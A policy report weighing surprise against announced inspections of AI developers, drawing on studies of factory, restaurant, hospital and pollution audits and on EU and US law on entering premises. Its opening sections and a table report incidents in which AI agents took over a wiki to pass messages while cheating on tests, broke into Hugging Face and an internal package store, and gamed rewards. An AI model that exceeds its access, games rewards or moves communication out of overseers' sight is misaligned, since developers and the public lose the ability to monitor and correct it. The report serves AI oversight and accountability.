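On 4 September, researchers reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages while cheating on tests. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that OpenAI officials had learned of the takeover weeks earlier and kept it secret while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. Some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to investigate the wider pattern further.

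Outsiders soon found that OpenAI's agents had used more websites than previously known. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, told Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters that he had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that the agents had used between May and July. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gives a lower figure of at least 12. *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports more than ten, based on six independent investigations. Reuters also noted that the agents' activity on these sites did not amount to hacking.

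OpenAI replied that its review had so far found nothing else as serious or as large as the Hugging Face break-in, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. OpenAI also promised to soon publish a framework for reporting such behavior. Its reply about the review is compatible with the allegation, because it could be true even if OpenAI had kept quiet about a smaller incident.

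If the allegation is right, this was concealment of something that left durable records. The messages were on other people's websites, some of them two decades old, where outsiders could find them without OpenAI's help. Inspectors at OpenAI in August would have done best to talk to the staff who were looking into it. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but the broader pattern was out of scope, so the remark ended up in a footnote. A wider scope would have helped more than surprise, which might have helped a little by giving managers less time to decide what staff should leave out.

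The package store was a milder case of delay. OpenAI's responders knew by 5 July that someone or something had taken it over, and they told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. The public heard about it on 5 August, when OpenAI researchers presented their findings, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). A month is not obviously too long for a company in the middle of an investigation, but an inspector who visited during that month would have needed OpenAI's files to learn of the takeover.

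### Counting the cases

The table sorts ten failures into the three classes: reversible, recorded and unknown. Anthropic's first three test incidents count as one case because a single search found them. The last column is a judgment that assumes inspectors had good access and came while the problem existed.

| Failure | Time until the company recognized it | How it came to light | Class | Would a surprise visit have found it? |
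|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents take over an internal package store, June 2026 | 9 days | A crash and a security alert | Unknown | Perhaps, by following up the alert of 27 June |
| OpenAI: agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | 9 days | Hugging Face noticed first, then OpenAI had an alert | Unknown | Probably not, but it could have found the missing monitoring |
| Anthropic: three test incidents, from April 2026 | Up to 3 months | A search after OpenAI's announcement | Unknown | Yes, if inspectors tested the internet connection |
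| Anthropic: a fourth test incident, January 2026 | 7 months | Preparation for METR's investigation | Unknown | Yes, if inspectors tested the internet connection |
| Meta: a test incident, reported August 2026 | Unclear | Insiders spoke to a journalist | Unknown | Perhaps, most easily at Irregular |
| Anthropic: a model games its rewards, February 2026 | About 3 days | Staff noticed odd notes | Unknown | No |
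| Anthropic: accidental training on written reasoning | Unclear | Anthropic found and disclosed it | Unknown | Unlikely |
| Google: accidental penalty on written reasoning | Unclear | Google disclosed it | Unknown | Unlikely |
| OpenAI: a model gains limited internet access, September 2026 | Unclear | Apparently OpenAI itself | Unknown | Perhaps, by testing the repairs made since July |
| OpenAI: agents use a German wiki and other sites, May to July 2026 | Unclear, but weeks before the public knew | Outside researchers and insiders | Recorded | Perhaps, through staff |

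Nine of the ten failures were unknown to the company, one was recorded and none was reversible. Meta's case would also count as recorded if the company had meant to say nothing. Surprise would not clearly have been decisive in any of the cases, and only the German wiki case gives much reason to think it could have helped at all.

Outsiders played some part in five of the ten cases: a victim, a competitor's announcement, a planned investigation, a journalist and independent researchers. No inspector discovered any of the ten, although METR's announced visit to Anthropic in March exposed gaps in monitoring.

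The cases are not independent. Seven of them involve agents that reached systems or websites they should have stayed out of, and the Hugging Face incident led, directly or indirectly, to the discovery of both Anthropic cases about testing. A different scandal in July, such as one about stolen models, might have prompted different searches and produced a different table.

### What a list of known failures leaves out

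This list cannot include successful concealment. The count of zero for reversible practices would be the same whether no developer had ever staged anything for visitors or some had without being found out. Developers have also had little occasion to stage anything, since there have been only two embedded assessments so far, both by invitation.

The count of known cases reveals little about how common each kind of failure is, because nobody knows what percentage of each kind becomes public. Suppose, for illustration, that the public eventually learns of 60% of the failures that developers were unaware of and 5% of those that they concealed. Nine known failures of the first kind would then suggest about 15 in total, and one known concealed failure would suggest 20. If the public instead learned of 50% of concealed failures, that one case would suggest only 2. Even if the real percentages were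 known, an estimate based on a single concealed failure would be unreliable.

The table also omits failures that nobody has found. A version drawn up in July would not have included Anthropic's January incident. The table doesn't show which developers are the least safe, either. Anthropic accounts for four rows partly because it searched 481 million transcripts and published the results, while xAI and the Chinese developers don't appear at all. A developer that never searches for failures has none to disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report incidents start only when a company knows about them, and that finding out is expensive. A strict duty to report could therefore discourage companies from looking very hard.

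Public lists also favor dramatic incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, and wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious. Inspectors could compare such a log with what staff remember. If several engineers described an incident that was missing from it, that would be evidence of concealment, or at least of bad record-keeping.

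## When surprise visits found more than announced ones

Short and colleagues made the largest comparison of announced and unannounced visits, using nearly 17,000 factory audits. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per visit, and about 0.2 more when the factory wasn't expecting them. That is a small difference, considering how hard some factories try to deceive auditors. Studies of restaurants found larger differences, and a randomized trial in hospitals found no clear difference.

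### The same factory with and without notice

The factory audits took place in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, with about 70% of the audits in China. About 22% were unannounced, and factories had several weeks' notice of the rest.

In the raw data, the correlation between surprise and the number of violations is zero. This is misleading, because surprise visits were more common in richer countries, where auditors tended to find fewer violations anyway. Short and colleagues therefore compared each factory with itself, using a model of roughly this form:

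ln(expected violations) = the factory's usual level + 0.029 × surprise + other factors

The surprise variable is 1 for an unannounced audit and 0 for an announced one. The other variables include the year, who paid for the audit, the audit team's size and training, and the factory's number of previous audits. Unannounced audits were associated with about 3% more violations than announced ones at the same factory (e^0.029 ≈ 1.03).

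This difference could be due to chance. The p-value is 0.15, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 15% of the time even if surprise had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% fewer violations to 7% more.

Other features of the audit had clearer effects. Auditors recorded 0.6 fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid, an estimated effect about three times as large as that of announcing the audit. They recorded 0.3 fewer when a team member had been to the factory before. Mixed-gender teams recorded nearly half a violation more than all-male teams.

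There are several reasons to think that the estimate for surprise could be too low:

- Buyers usually decided which visits to announce, and they didn't do so at random. A buyer that had started to take working conditions more seriously might have pressed a factory to improve and switched to surprise visits at the same time. (The bias could also go the other way, if buyers sent surprise auditors after hearing that something was wrong.)
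- Only factories that had both kinds of visit contribute to the comparison. If a factory received nothing but surprise visits and behaved well all year as a result, the estimate gives surprise no credit for it.
- The count treats all violations alike. A locked exit adds one to the total, and so does an unmarked aisle. Surprise could expose more of the dangerous violations without changing the total much.
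- Many of the violations are hard to hide. Eight of the items on the auditors' list concern toilets, and another is a lack of emergency exits, which a factory can't easily correct in a few weeks.

The last point could matter a lot. If a factory can hide only a fifth of its violations before an announced visit, and a surprise visit uncovers 15% more of those, the total rises by just 3%, which is the increase Short and colleagues found.

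The estimate is larger without each factory's first audit, some of which may have assessed factories that the buyer had not yet hired. In the remaining 9,266 audits, surprise adds about 8% to the number of violations found (confidence interval 2% to 14%). That is nearly as large as the effect of payment by the supplier, which reduces the number by 9% in the same audits.

Factories may learn what to hide from their first audit, when they see what auditors look for. Average violations fell from 9.1 at the first audit to 6.6 at the second and 5.4 at the third, which could reflect better conditions, better hiding or both. But Short and colleagues ran this version to check their other findings, and it is the only one of the five in their main table that shows a clear effect of surprise, so it is weak evidence.

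Only 590 of the audits were of electronics factories, and there is no separate estimate for them. The results mostly describe factories that make clothing and accessories, and a large group whose industry is unknown.

### Finding problems and getting them fixed

Two of the researchers, Short and Toffel, later gave managers firmer advice than these numbers support. In *Manage the Suppliers That Could Harm Your Brand* (2021), they wrote that their research had shown that unannounced audits reveal more problems. Harvard Business School's summary of the article lists "unannounced" first among the features of the most precise audits. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean a more precise audit, since an auditor who writes up trivial or imaginary problems will also report more. But auditors who miss problems are probably the bigger worry in factories.

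The same article recommends announcing audits in advance if the buyer wants the factory to improve. This advice comes from a study by Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, which followed 4,940 suppliers from one audit to the next, apparently using the same auditing firm's records. It measured the change as

ln[(violations now + 1) / (violations at the previous audit + 1)].

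Adding 1 lets factories with no violations stay in the data. Average violations fell by 22%, from 7.2 to 5.6. They fell by 23% if the previous audit had been announced and by 19% if it had been a surprise.

After announced audits, factories also improved more if the auditors were highly trained, but after surprise audits the improvement was about the same regardless of the auditors' training.

Hugill and colleagues attribute this to trust. Brand managers and auditors told them that a surprise visit makes the auditor seem like a policeman, and that factories sometimes turn surprise auditors away. A manager given notice may be more willing to discuss why a problem arose, and a well-trained auditor can then suggest a solution.

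So surprise can be better for finding problems and worse for getting them fixed. Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. An announced audit that records 6.5 violations, followed by a 23% improvement, leads to about 1.5 fewer violations, while a surprise audit that records 6.7, followed by a 19% improvement, leads to about 1.3 fewer. The announced audit does slightly better by this estimate, but the estimate ignores how serious the violations are. If a factory unlocks its fire exit for an announced visit and locks it again afterwards, the auditor won't list the locked exit as a problem to correct.

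The evidence on improvement also has weaknesses. Unlike the study of detection, it compares different factories, and buyers who announce their audits may do other things that help suppliers improve. When Hugill and colleagues excluded pairs of audits that were unusually close together or far apart, the advantage of announcing shrank slightly and its p-value rose to 0.08. But their result may understate that advantage, because if factories hide violations before an announced audit, the starting count is too low and later improvement is harder to see.

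More importantly, "improvement" here means that the next auditor recorded fewer violations. A manager who spends a day with a well-trained auditor learns what auditors notice, and could then fix problems or hide them. The study accounts for whether the next visit was announced, but some ways of hiding violations work even during a surprise visit. To learn whether a factory had fixed its problems or hidden them, somebody would have to follow the announced audit with a separate check that the factory could not prepare for.

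The advice to announce visits best fits problems that an AI developer doesn't know about, such as the fourth incident that Anthropic found while preparing for METR.

### A few hours' notice in Los Angeles

Restaurant inspections give a better idea of how much difference a very short warning makes. Health inspectors in Los Angeles County don't announce their visits, but many hotels, food courts and grocery stores contain several separate food businesses. If an inspector visits more than one of them on the same day, staff at the later ones may see her coming.

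Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared 1,913 of these businesses with themselves, across 9,545 inspections. Some days an inspector visited only one business at the site, so the visit was a real surprise. On others she visited several. The surprise visits found:

- 7.75% more violations overall
- 12% more critical violations
- 16% more major critical violations, the most serious kind

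Businesses have good reason to care, because most must display a letter grade in the window and Yelp publishes it. The effect is modest in absolute terms. Major violations turned up about once in every six inspections on the shared days, so a 16% increase means about one more for every 36 inspections. The 16% estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 30%.

Makofske regards these figures as a lower bound. Even on a shared day, the first business the inspector visits gets no warning, but the data don't record which one it was. If the inspector always visited exactly two, half of the businesses counted as warned would in fact have had no warning. The true difference in total violations between a surprised business and a warned one would then be about 17%, roughly double the published figure.

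Another possible explanation is that an inspector with three kitchens to visit spends less time in each and therefore finds less. The published comparison can't separate the effect of rushing from the effect of advance warning, but it largely rules out differences between inspectors, because nearly every business had the same inspector each time.

Kitchen staff who hear that an inspector is next door have time to throw out old food or wash their hands, but not to replace the refrigerator. The Los Angeles figures suggest that even a few hours' warning or less may be enough for staff to remove some problems, including serious ones, so it is a concern if inspectors face a long wait at an AI developer's reception.

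### When everybody knows the date

In Maricopa County, Arizona, the pandemic created a comparison with much longer notice. From May 2020, inspectors had to use video calls, scheduled in advance, to examine food businesses that served vulnerable people, such as hospitals and nursing homes. Most other food businesses continued to get ordinary visits.

Inspectors can miss things on camera that they would notice in the room, so a fall in total violations during scheduled video inspections could reflect the format rather than the advance notice. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, therefore tracked five violations that inspectors detect by carrying out tests in both formats. The scheduled video calls found 53% fewer of these violations, relative to earlier levels and to what ordinary unannounced inspections were finding at the time.

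The fall in these five violations reversed completely when inspectors next came in person, which would not have happened if the businesses had used the notice to fix their problems permanently.

Compared with the average before the pandemic, the video calls found 41% fewer violations overall, and the next visit in person found 28% more. The higher count on return suggests that conditions got worse while businesses faced no surprise visits. Makofske interprets it as a loss of deterrence, although inspectors returning after a long absence might also have looked harder.

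Because the format was video, somebody at the business presumably chose what to show on camera, even for the five tests. The 53% is therefore better evidence about inspections where the company controls both the date and what inspectors see than about the effect of notice alone. A developer that shares its screen with outside evaluators on an agreed day would have much the same control.

Evidence from air pollution doesn't depend on an inspector. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors measure the air only once every six days, on a public schedule, so polluters could emit more on the other five. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data, which cover every day, to check whether they did.

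The air was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. Pollution dropped briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments, which were among those that stood to lose from a bad reading, helped coordinate the reductions. The American Economic Association notes that the places with the largest gaps tend to have wood product manufacturing or mining.

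Zou's study compares watched days with unwatched ones, so it doesn't estimate how much more a surprise inspection would find. It does show that a predictable schedule can make official measurements unrepresentative even when each one is accurate. Similarly, a developer could run its best monitors only when it expected outsiders to look, and the outsiders would record accurate data that didn't reflect its usual monitoring.

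### Hospitals with little reason to prepare

The best-designed comparison found the least benefit from surprise. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial at 23 Danish public hospitals, which tested whether surveyors found more breaches of the national accreditation standards when they arrived unannounced.

The researchers gave every hospital a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, and let it assume that the survey would take place on the two days before. It did at 11 hospitals, but at the other 12 the surveyors arrived about three months early. Surveyors were also assigned to hospitals at random, in teams of a doctor and a nurse. The teams checked up to 113 indicators in each department they visited, for a total of 16,202 measurements.

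Hospitals that expected the visit fully met 96.5% of the indicators, and hospitals visited without notice fully met 96.0%. After adjustment, the difference was 0.6 percentage points (p = 0.54). For six standards critical to patient safety, the difference was similar and also not significant. Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced surveys were no more effective at detecting problems than announced ones.

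That conclusion is stronger than the data justify. The hospitals with notice failed only about 3.5% of the indicators, so a difference of 0.6 percentage points means about 17% more failures. That is a larger relative increase than the 3% at factories or the 8% at Los Angeles restaurants. The confidence interval runs from 37% fewer failures to 71% more. Ehlers and colleagues designed the trial to detect a doubling of failures, from 5% to 10%. It is good evidence against an effect that big, but it can't rule out the smaller effects that other studies found.

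The trial also had fewer than 16,202 independent observations, because results from the same hospital were correlated. The correlation was 0.11, whereas the researchers had assumed 0.01 when planning the trial. With 23 hospitals, one or two bad ones could greatly affect the overall result.

Even so, there are good reasons to expect a small effect in this trial. The researchers had agreed not to publish the individual results or let them affect accreditation, so managers had no formal reason to prepare for either kind of visit. Ehlers and colleagues mention rumors that some managers deliberately did nothing because the paperwork annoyed them, but couldn't confirm them. If hospitals with notice didn't use it, the trial effectively compared two groups of unprepared hospitals.

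Surveyors in the trial reported no shortage of time, data or staff on surprise visits, and said that hospitals had reacted well. This is some evidence against the complaint that surprise makes inspections unworkable, although hospitals have their staff and records on site, which may not be true of AI developers.

Accreditation bodies elsewhere have adopted short notice without waiting for better evidence. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment*, the protocol for an Australian study, the main US accreditation body introduced unannounced visits in 2006 on the premise that it was the "right thing to do". Ehlers and colleagues say that studies of hospital performance since then have not made the effect clear. Australia trialled short-notice assessments in 2017 and later made them compulsory for all hospitals. An earlier Australian pilot had suggested that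 more organizations would miss the accreditation threshold if they had little time to prepare.

### Drug factories and the problem of different inspectors

Drug manufacturing should be a good test of whether surprise visits find more, because a failed inspection can be very expensive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally announced its inspections of foreign factories. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Analyze Developments with Unannounced FDA Inspections of Foreign Facilities* (2023) describes how the agency restarted a pilot program of unannounced visits in India and started another in China. Together, the two countries have more than a third of the foreign drug establishments that supply the US market.

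The FDA set up its pilot program without a good plan for measuring the effect of surprise. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the agency first work out what information it would need to evaluate the pilot. Otherwise it wouldn't know whether unannounced visits were worth extending to other countries. According to GAO, the FDA had made progress with the pilot by May 2024. But in the 2023 fiscal year it carried out 621 inspections abroad and 444 at home, 36% fewer in total than in 2019, partly because it was short of investigators.

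A simple comparison of results from announced and unannounced visits would be hard to interpret because investigators vary in strictness. Pharma Manufacturing's *10 companies hit by FDA’s 2025 inspection crackdown* reports a congressional analysis of a decade of FDA inspections, which showed that some investigators found problems at almost every site while others rarely cited any. If the stricter investigators happened to make the surprise visits, surprise would look effective even if it made no difference.

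One unusually strict or lenient investigator can shift the average more easily when an agency has few investigators. In November 2021, eight of the 20 posts in the FDA's group of investigators who work only on foreign drug inspections were vacant, as were five of the 15 drug investigator posts in its Chinese and Indian offices. An inspectorate for AI developers would probably be smaller still, at least at first.

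The Danish trial avoided the problem by assigning surveyors at random, and the Los Angeles study mostly compared visits by the same inspector. The FDA could send each investigator on both kinds of visit and choose at random which sites get notice.

### What separates the results

The percentages in the table show how much more inspectors found without notice than with it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from each study's figures.

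| Comparison | Notice when the visit was expected | What a bad result could cost | Effect of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, all audits (Short and colleagues) | Several weeks | Orders | 3% more violations (−1% to 7%) |
| Factories, without first audits (Short and colleagues) | Several weeks | Orders | 8% more violations (2% to 14%) |
| Los Angeles food businesses (Makofske) | Same day | A worse public grade | 8% more violations (4% to 12%), 16% more of the most serious |
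| Maricopa food businesses (Makofske) | A scheduled video call | Recorded health violations | About twice as many of five testable violations |
| Danish hospitals (Ehlers and colleagues) | An agreed date | Nothing official | 17% more failures (−37% to 71%) |
| US air quality (Zou) | A fixed six-day cycle | A breach of federal standards | Dirtier air on unwatched days |

The results for all factory audits, Los Angeles and Denmark are all consistent with surprise increasing the number of recorded problems by 5% everywhere. Their p-values differ partly because some of the estimates are more precise than others, so the results don't really support dividing the studies into those where surprise worked and those where it didn't.

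Maricopa is the clear exception. Businesses there knew exactly when the inspector would come, they probably had some control over what she saw, and the comparison covers a few specific violations rather than a long list. That narrower comparison may explain much of the difference from factories, because an average over everything an auditor can record includes many problems that no factory could hide in time.

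The other condition is that the company has a reason to prepare. The Danish hospitals had almost no reason to. Comparing them with restaurants is weak evidence for this condition, because hospitals and restaurants differ in many ways. Zou's result is more persuasive because the comparison is within one study. Pollution fell most on monitored days when the risk of breaking the standard was high.

Surprise inspections therefore seem most useful when a bad result would hurt the organization being inspected and the problem is easy to fix temporarily. Problems with an AI developer's monitoring and permission settings are clearly easy to fix temporarily, but whether a bad result would hurt the developer depends on what happens after the report.

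None of these studies supports a specific figure for AI developers. The invented example of a practice that a company can hide in a day used a fourfold increase. That is larger than any effect researchers have measured, although no study isolated a practice that the company was known to be hiding. A general increase of 5% or 10% in findings would hardly justify the disruption. A surprise visit is easier to justify if it targets the few most important settings that somebody could change before an announced visit.

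No one will be able to repeat the Los Angeles study on AI developers either, because an inspectorate that visited five developers four times a year would need almost 500 years to collect 9,545 inspections. Zou's method is more practical because it needs many days of data but not many companies. Inspectors could compare a developer's monitoring coverage in the week of their visit with its coverage in the months before and after. If the developer monitored its agents much more closely that week than in any other, the inspectors would have learned something even if they found nothing wrong on the day.

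## Getting in without warning

As of December 2026, no law written for AI gives officials a clear right to enter, without notice, the offices where a developer trains and tests its models. Several laws let officials demand documents, and one European power of entry probably covers some of a developer's products. The outsiders who do get in are evaluators the companies have invited.

### Demanding documents and entering premises

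When investigators demand documents, the company learns what they are interested in and has until a deadline to search its own files and decide which ones answer the request. Investigators with a right of entry can choose what to look at, and they may see a practice before anyone stops it. A right of entry therefore matters most for practices that a company can stop or undo.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies on documents and testimony. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands that were each more than 50 pages long. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC plans to make top executives testify. A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel such a demand, generally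 within 20 days. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce it.

The FTC's founding statute gives it access to the documents of a company under investigation "at all reasonable times", but nobody treats this as a right to arrive at an office unannounced and start reading. In 1924 the Supreme Court refused to let the FTC search tobacco companies' letters without some reason to think they contained relevant evidence.

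Federal agents with a search warrant can enter without notice, but a judge must first find probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and leaving AI agents unmonitored is not in itself a crime.

### What the AI laws allow

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 91 lets it demand documents, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a request for access must state its purpose and set a deadline, and neither article mentions entering premises.

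The omission was probably deliberate, because the Commission has that power under other laws. It can search offices in competition cases, and under the Digital Services Act it can inspect the premises of very large online platforms and require explanations of their algorithms. That act covers Google, Meta and X, but only for their platforms.

EU market surveillance law offers a narrower way in. Regulation 2019/1020, which governs checks on many kinds of product, provides for "unannounced on-site inspections" and for entry to business premises to gather evidence. These powers do not cover general-purpose models as such. However, Article 75 of the AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system if the same company developed both the system and its underlying model, as with ChatGPT. The AI Office could therefore probably make a surprise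 visit to check whether a chatbot tells users that it is a machine, but it would have more trouble justifying an inspection of the training logs. Regulation 2019/1020 also lets each member state decide whether its authorities need a court's permission, and it is unclear how that would work for an EU body.

Even an undisputed power would apply only inside the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin but do most of their research in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a new model that only its own staff are using.

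American state laws mostly require developers to report on themselves. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury) and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft required annual outside audits, but the legislature removed that requirement. The final law protects whistleblowers but gives officials no right to enter developers' premises.

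New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It puts oversight in the Department of Financial Services, which regularly sends its examiners into banks, but the Act does not seem to give those examiners the same access to AI developers.

Illinois comes closest to requiring an inspection, with the annual audit in SB 315. The auditor gets access through a contract with the developer, and the developer will normally know the date. Nothing in the audit clause stops the two from agreeing to an unannounced visit at some point in the year, but a developer has no obvious reason to suggest one.

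The White House accord of September 2026 is legally weaker but covers more of the industry. It is a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month. Under the accord, each company decides when its auditor can enter.

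| Route | Information | Entry | Notice to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | On demand | No | A written deadline |
| EU AI Act, products built on the developer's own model | On demand | Probably, inside the EU | Possibly none |
| California's SB 53 | Set reports | No | Not applicable |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Set reports | Apparently not | Not applicable |
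| Illinois's SB 315 | Through a hired auditor | If the contract allows it | Normally an agreed date |
| White House accord | Through a hired auditor | If the company agrees | Normally an agreed date |
| FTC demand | Documents and testimony | No | Usually weeks |
| Criminal search warrant | Whatever the warrant covers | Yes | None |
| Invited evaluators | By agreement | Yes | By agreement |

Congress could create a power of entry, but the Fourth Amendment would limit it. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without telling the owner, so the visit can still be a surprise, and they don't need to suspect a crime if they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. In a few closely regulated industries, officials can inspect without a warrant. In 2015 the Court said it had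 recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. A law for AI developers would be easier to defend in court if it provided for warrants, though obtaining one might take a day or two.

### Coming in by invitation

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the evaluators' job is to verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He called on governments to require the same of other companies. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough 2026), the promises include desks, access badges and a right to publish key findings, including what access the evaluators "received or didn't receive". Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed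 support within hours, and Altman then committed OpenAI to giving evaluators employee-like access too.

The evaluators replied on 18 September with a letter setting out conditions. It came from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, and dozens of people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), they asked for:

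- the same access to systems, data, tools and spaces as the company's own assessors
- unhampered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish, with protection from retaliation
- several evaluators with different specialities at each developer

None of these four conditions concerns timing, so an evaluator with all of them could still have to request access to each system a week in advance. Charnock and colleagues consider unannounced assessments but recommend continuous access instead.

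Anthropic has since carried out part of its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, and that SecureBio and Accenture would also act as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six got company equipment and workspace, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

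METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely and say which ones depended on redacted material, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Independence may also become a problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which makes Accenture a business partner as well as an examiner. The announcement also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should be able to see. Apollo Research's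 *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports giving evaluators access equivalent to that of employees, on the grounds that tests of a finished model could not have caught failures like the Hugging Face incident. Apollo has an interest in the outcome too, because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

A company can also withdraw an invitation. Amodei promised "ongoing" access, a weaker term than the "permanent" in Nolan's (2026) title, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. In November, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed embedded evaluators as one of five elements of federal legislation, which would make the access harder to withdraw.

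### How warning leaks

A site can still have time to prepare for an unannounced inspection. In the simplest case, a guard keeps the auditors waiting at the gate while managers get ready. To limit the wait, Apple said in its 2013 report on suppliers, its surprise auditors insisted on inspecting the factory within the hour. Under US law, if a drug factory delays, limits or refuses an FDA inspection, the agency can treat the drugs made there as adulterated. One example of delay in the FDA's guidance is leaving an investigator in a conference room for an unreasonable time without documents or anyone responsible to talk to.

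Travel arrangements can reveal an inspection before it starts. A foreign inspector may need a visa, an interpreter and a driver, and someone involved in providing these might warn the site. GAO has reported that the FDA often gave foreign drug factories as much as 12 weeks' notice, partly to make sure that the trip was worthwhile. In China, the local authorities may also know in advance. The Outlaw Ocean's *Can Social Audits Work in China?* cites testimony by the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour monitoring group, that factory managers and local police typically help to arrange social audits there. US customs officials told importers in 2023 that an audit had to be unannounced, among other things, to count as credible evidence against an accusation of forced labour.

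Nuclear safeguards partly solve the problem of visa applications revealing an upcoming inspection. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement many countries have signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency, governments must give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so inspectors don't have to apply before each trip. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice or, in exceptional cases, less.

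Neighbouring companies can also warn each other, as may have happened among the food businesses in Los Angeles. OpenAI and Anthropic are a short drive apart in San Francisco, and many of their employees know each other. If inspectors went to one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the second visit would hardly be a surprise. Arriving at both at the same time would solve this but require twice as many inspectors.

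Few people are qualified to carry out these inspections, so changes to their schedules can reveal that one is planned. If three well-known evaluators cancelled their meetings for the same week, colleagues would notice, and some of those colleagues have friends at the developers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use codenames for it. Inspection dates could get the same protection.

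### Rules against tip-offs

Charnock and colleagues cite a US nuclear regulation, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, as a precedent for on-site assessment. It requires a reactor's operator to provide office space for inspectors and give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and complied with security and safety controls. This right covers inspectors stationed at the plant and others whom the regulator has named as likely to visit. The operator must also ensure that its employees and contractors do not tell anyone else at the plant that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

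The Mine Act of 1977 requires federal inspectors to examine every underground mine in its entirety at least four times a year, without advance notice. Giving advance notice is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both.

A legal ban on advance warnings did not stop tip-offs at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. Guards at the gate announced inspectors over the radio, and surface staff passed the warning underground. During the inspectors' long ride to the coal face, crews could hang ventilation curtains, clear coal dust or stop work. Federal investigators concluded that the owner, Massey Energy, routinely gave these warnings, and that it recorded hazards in an internal book but omitted them from the official one.

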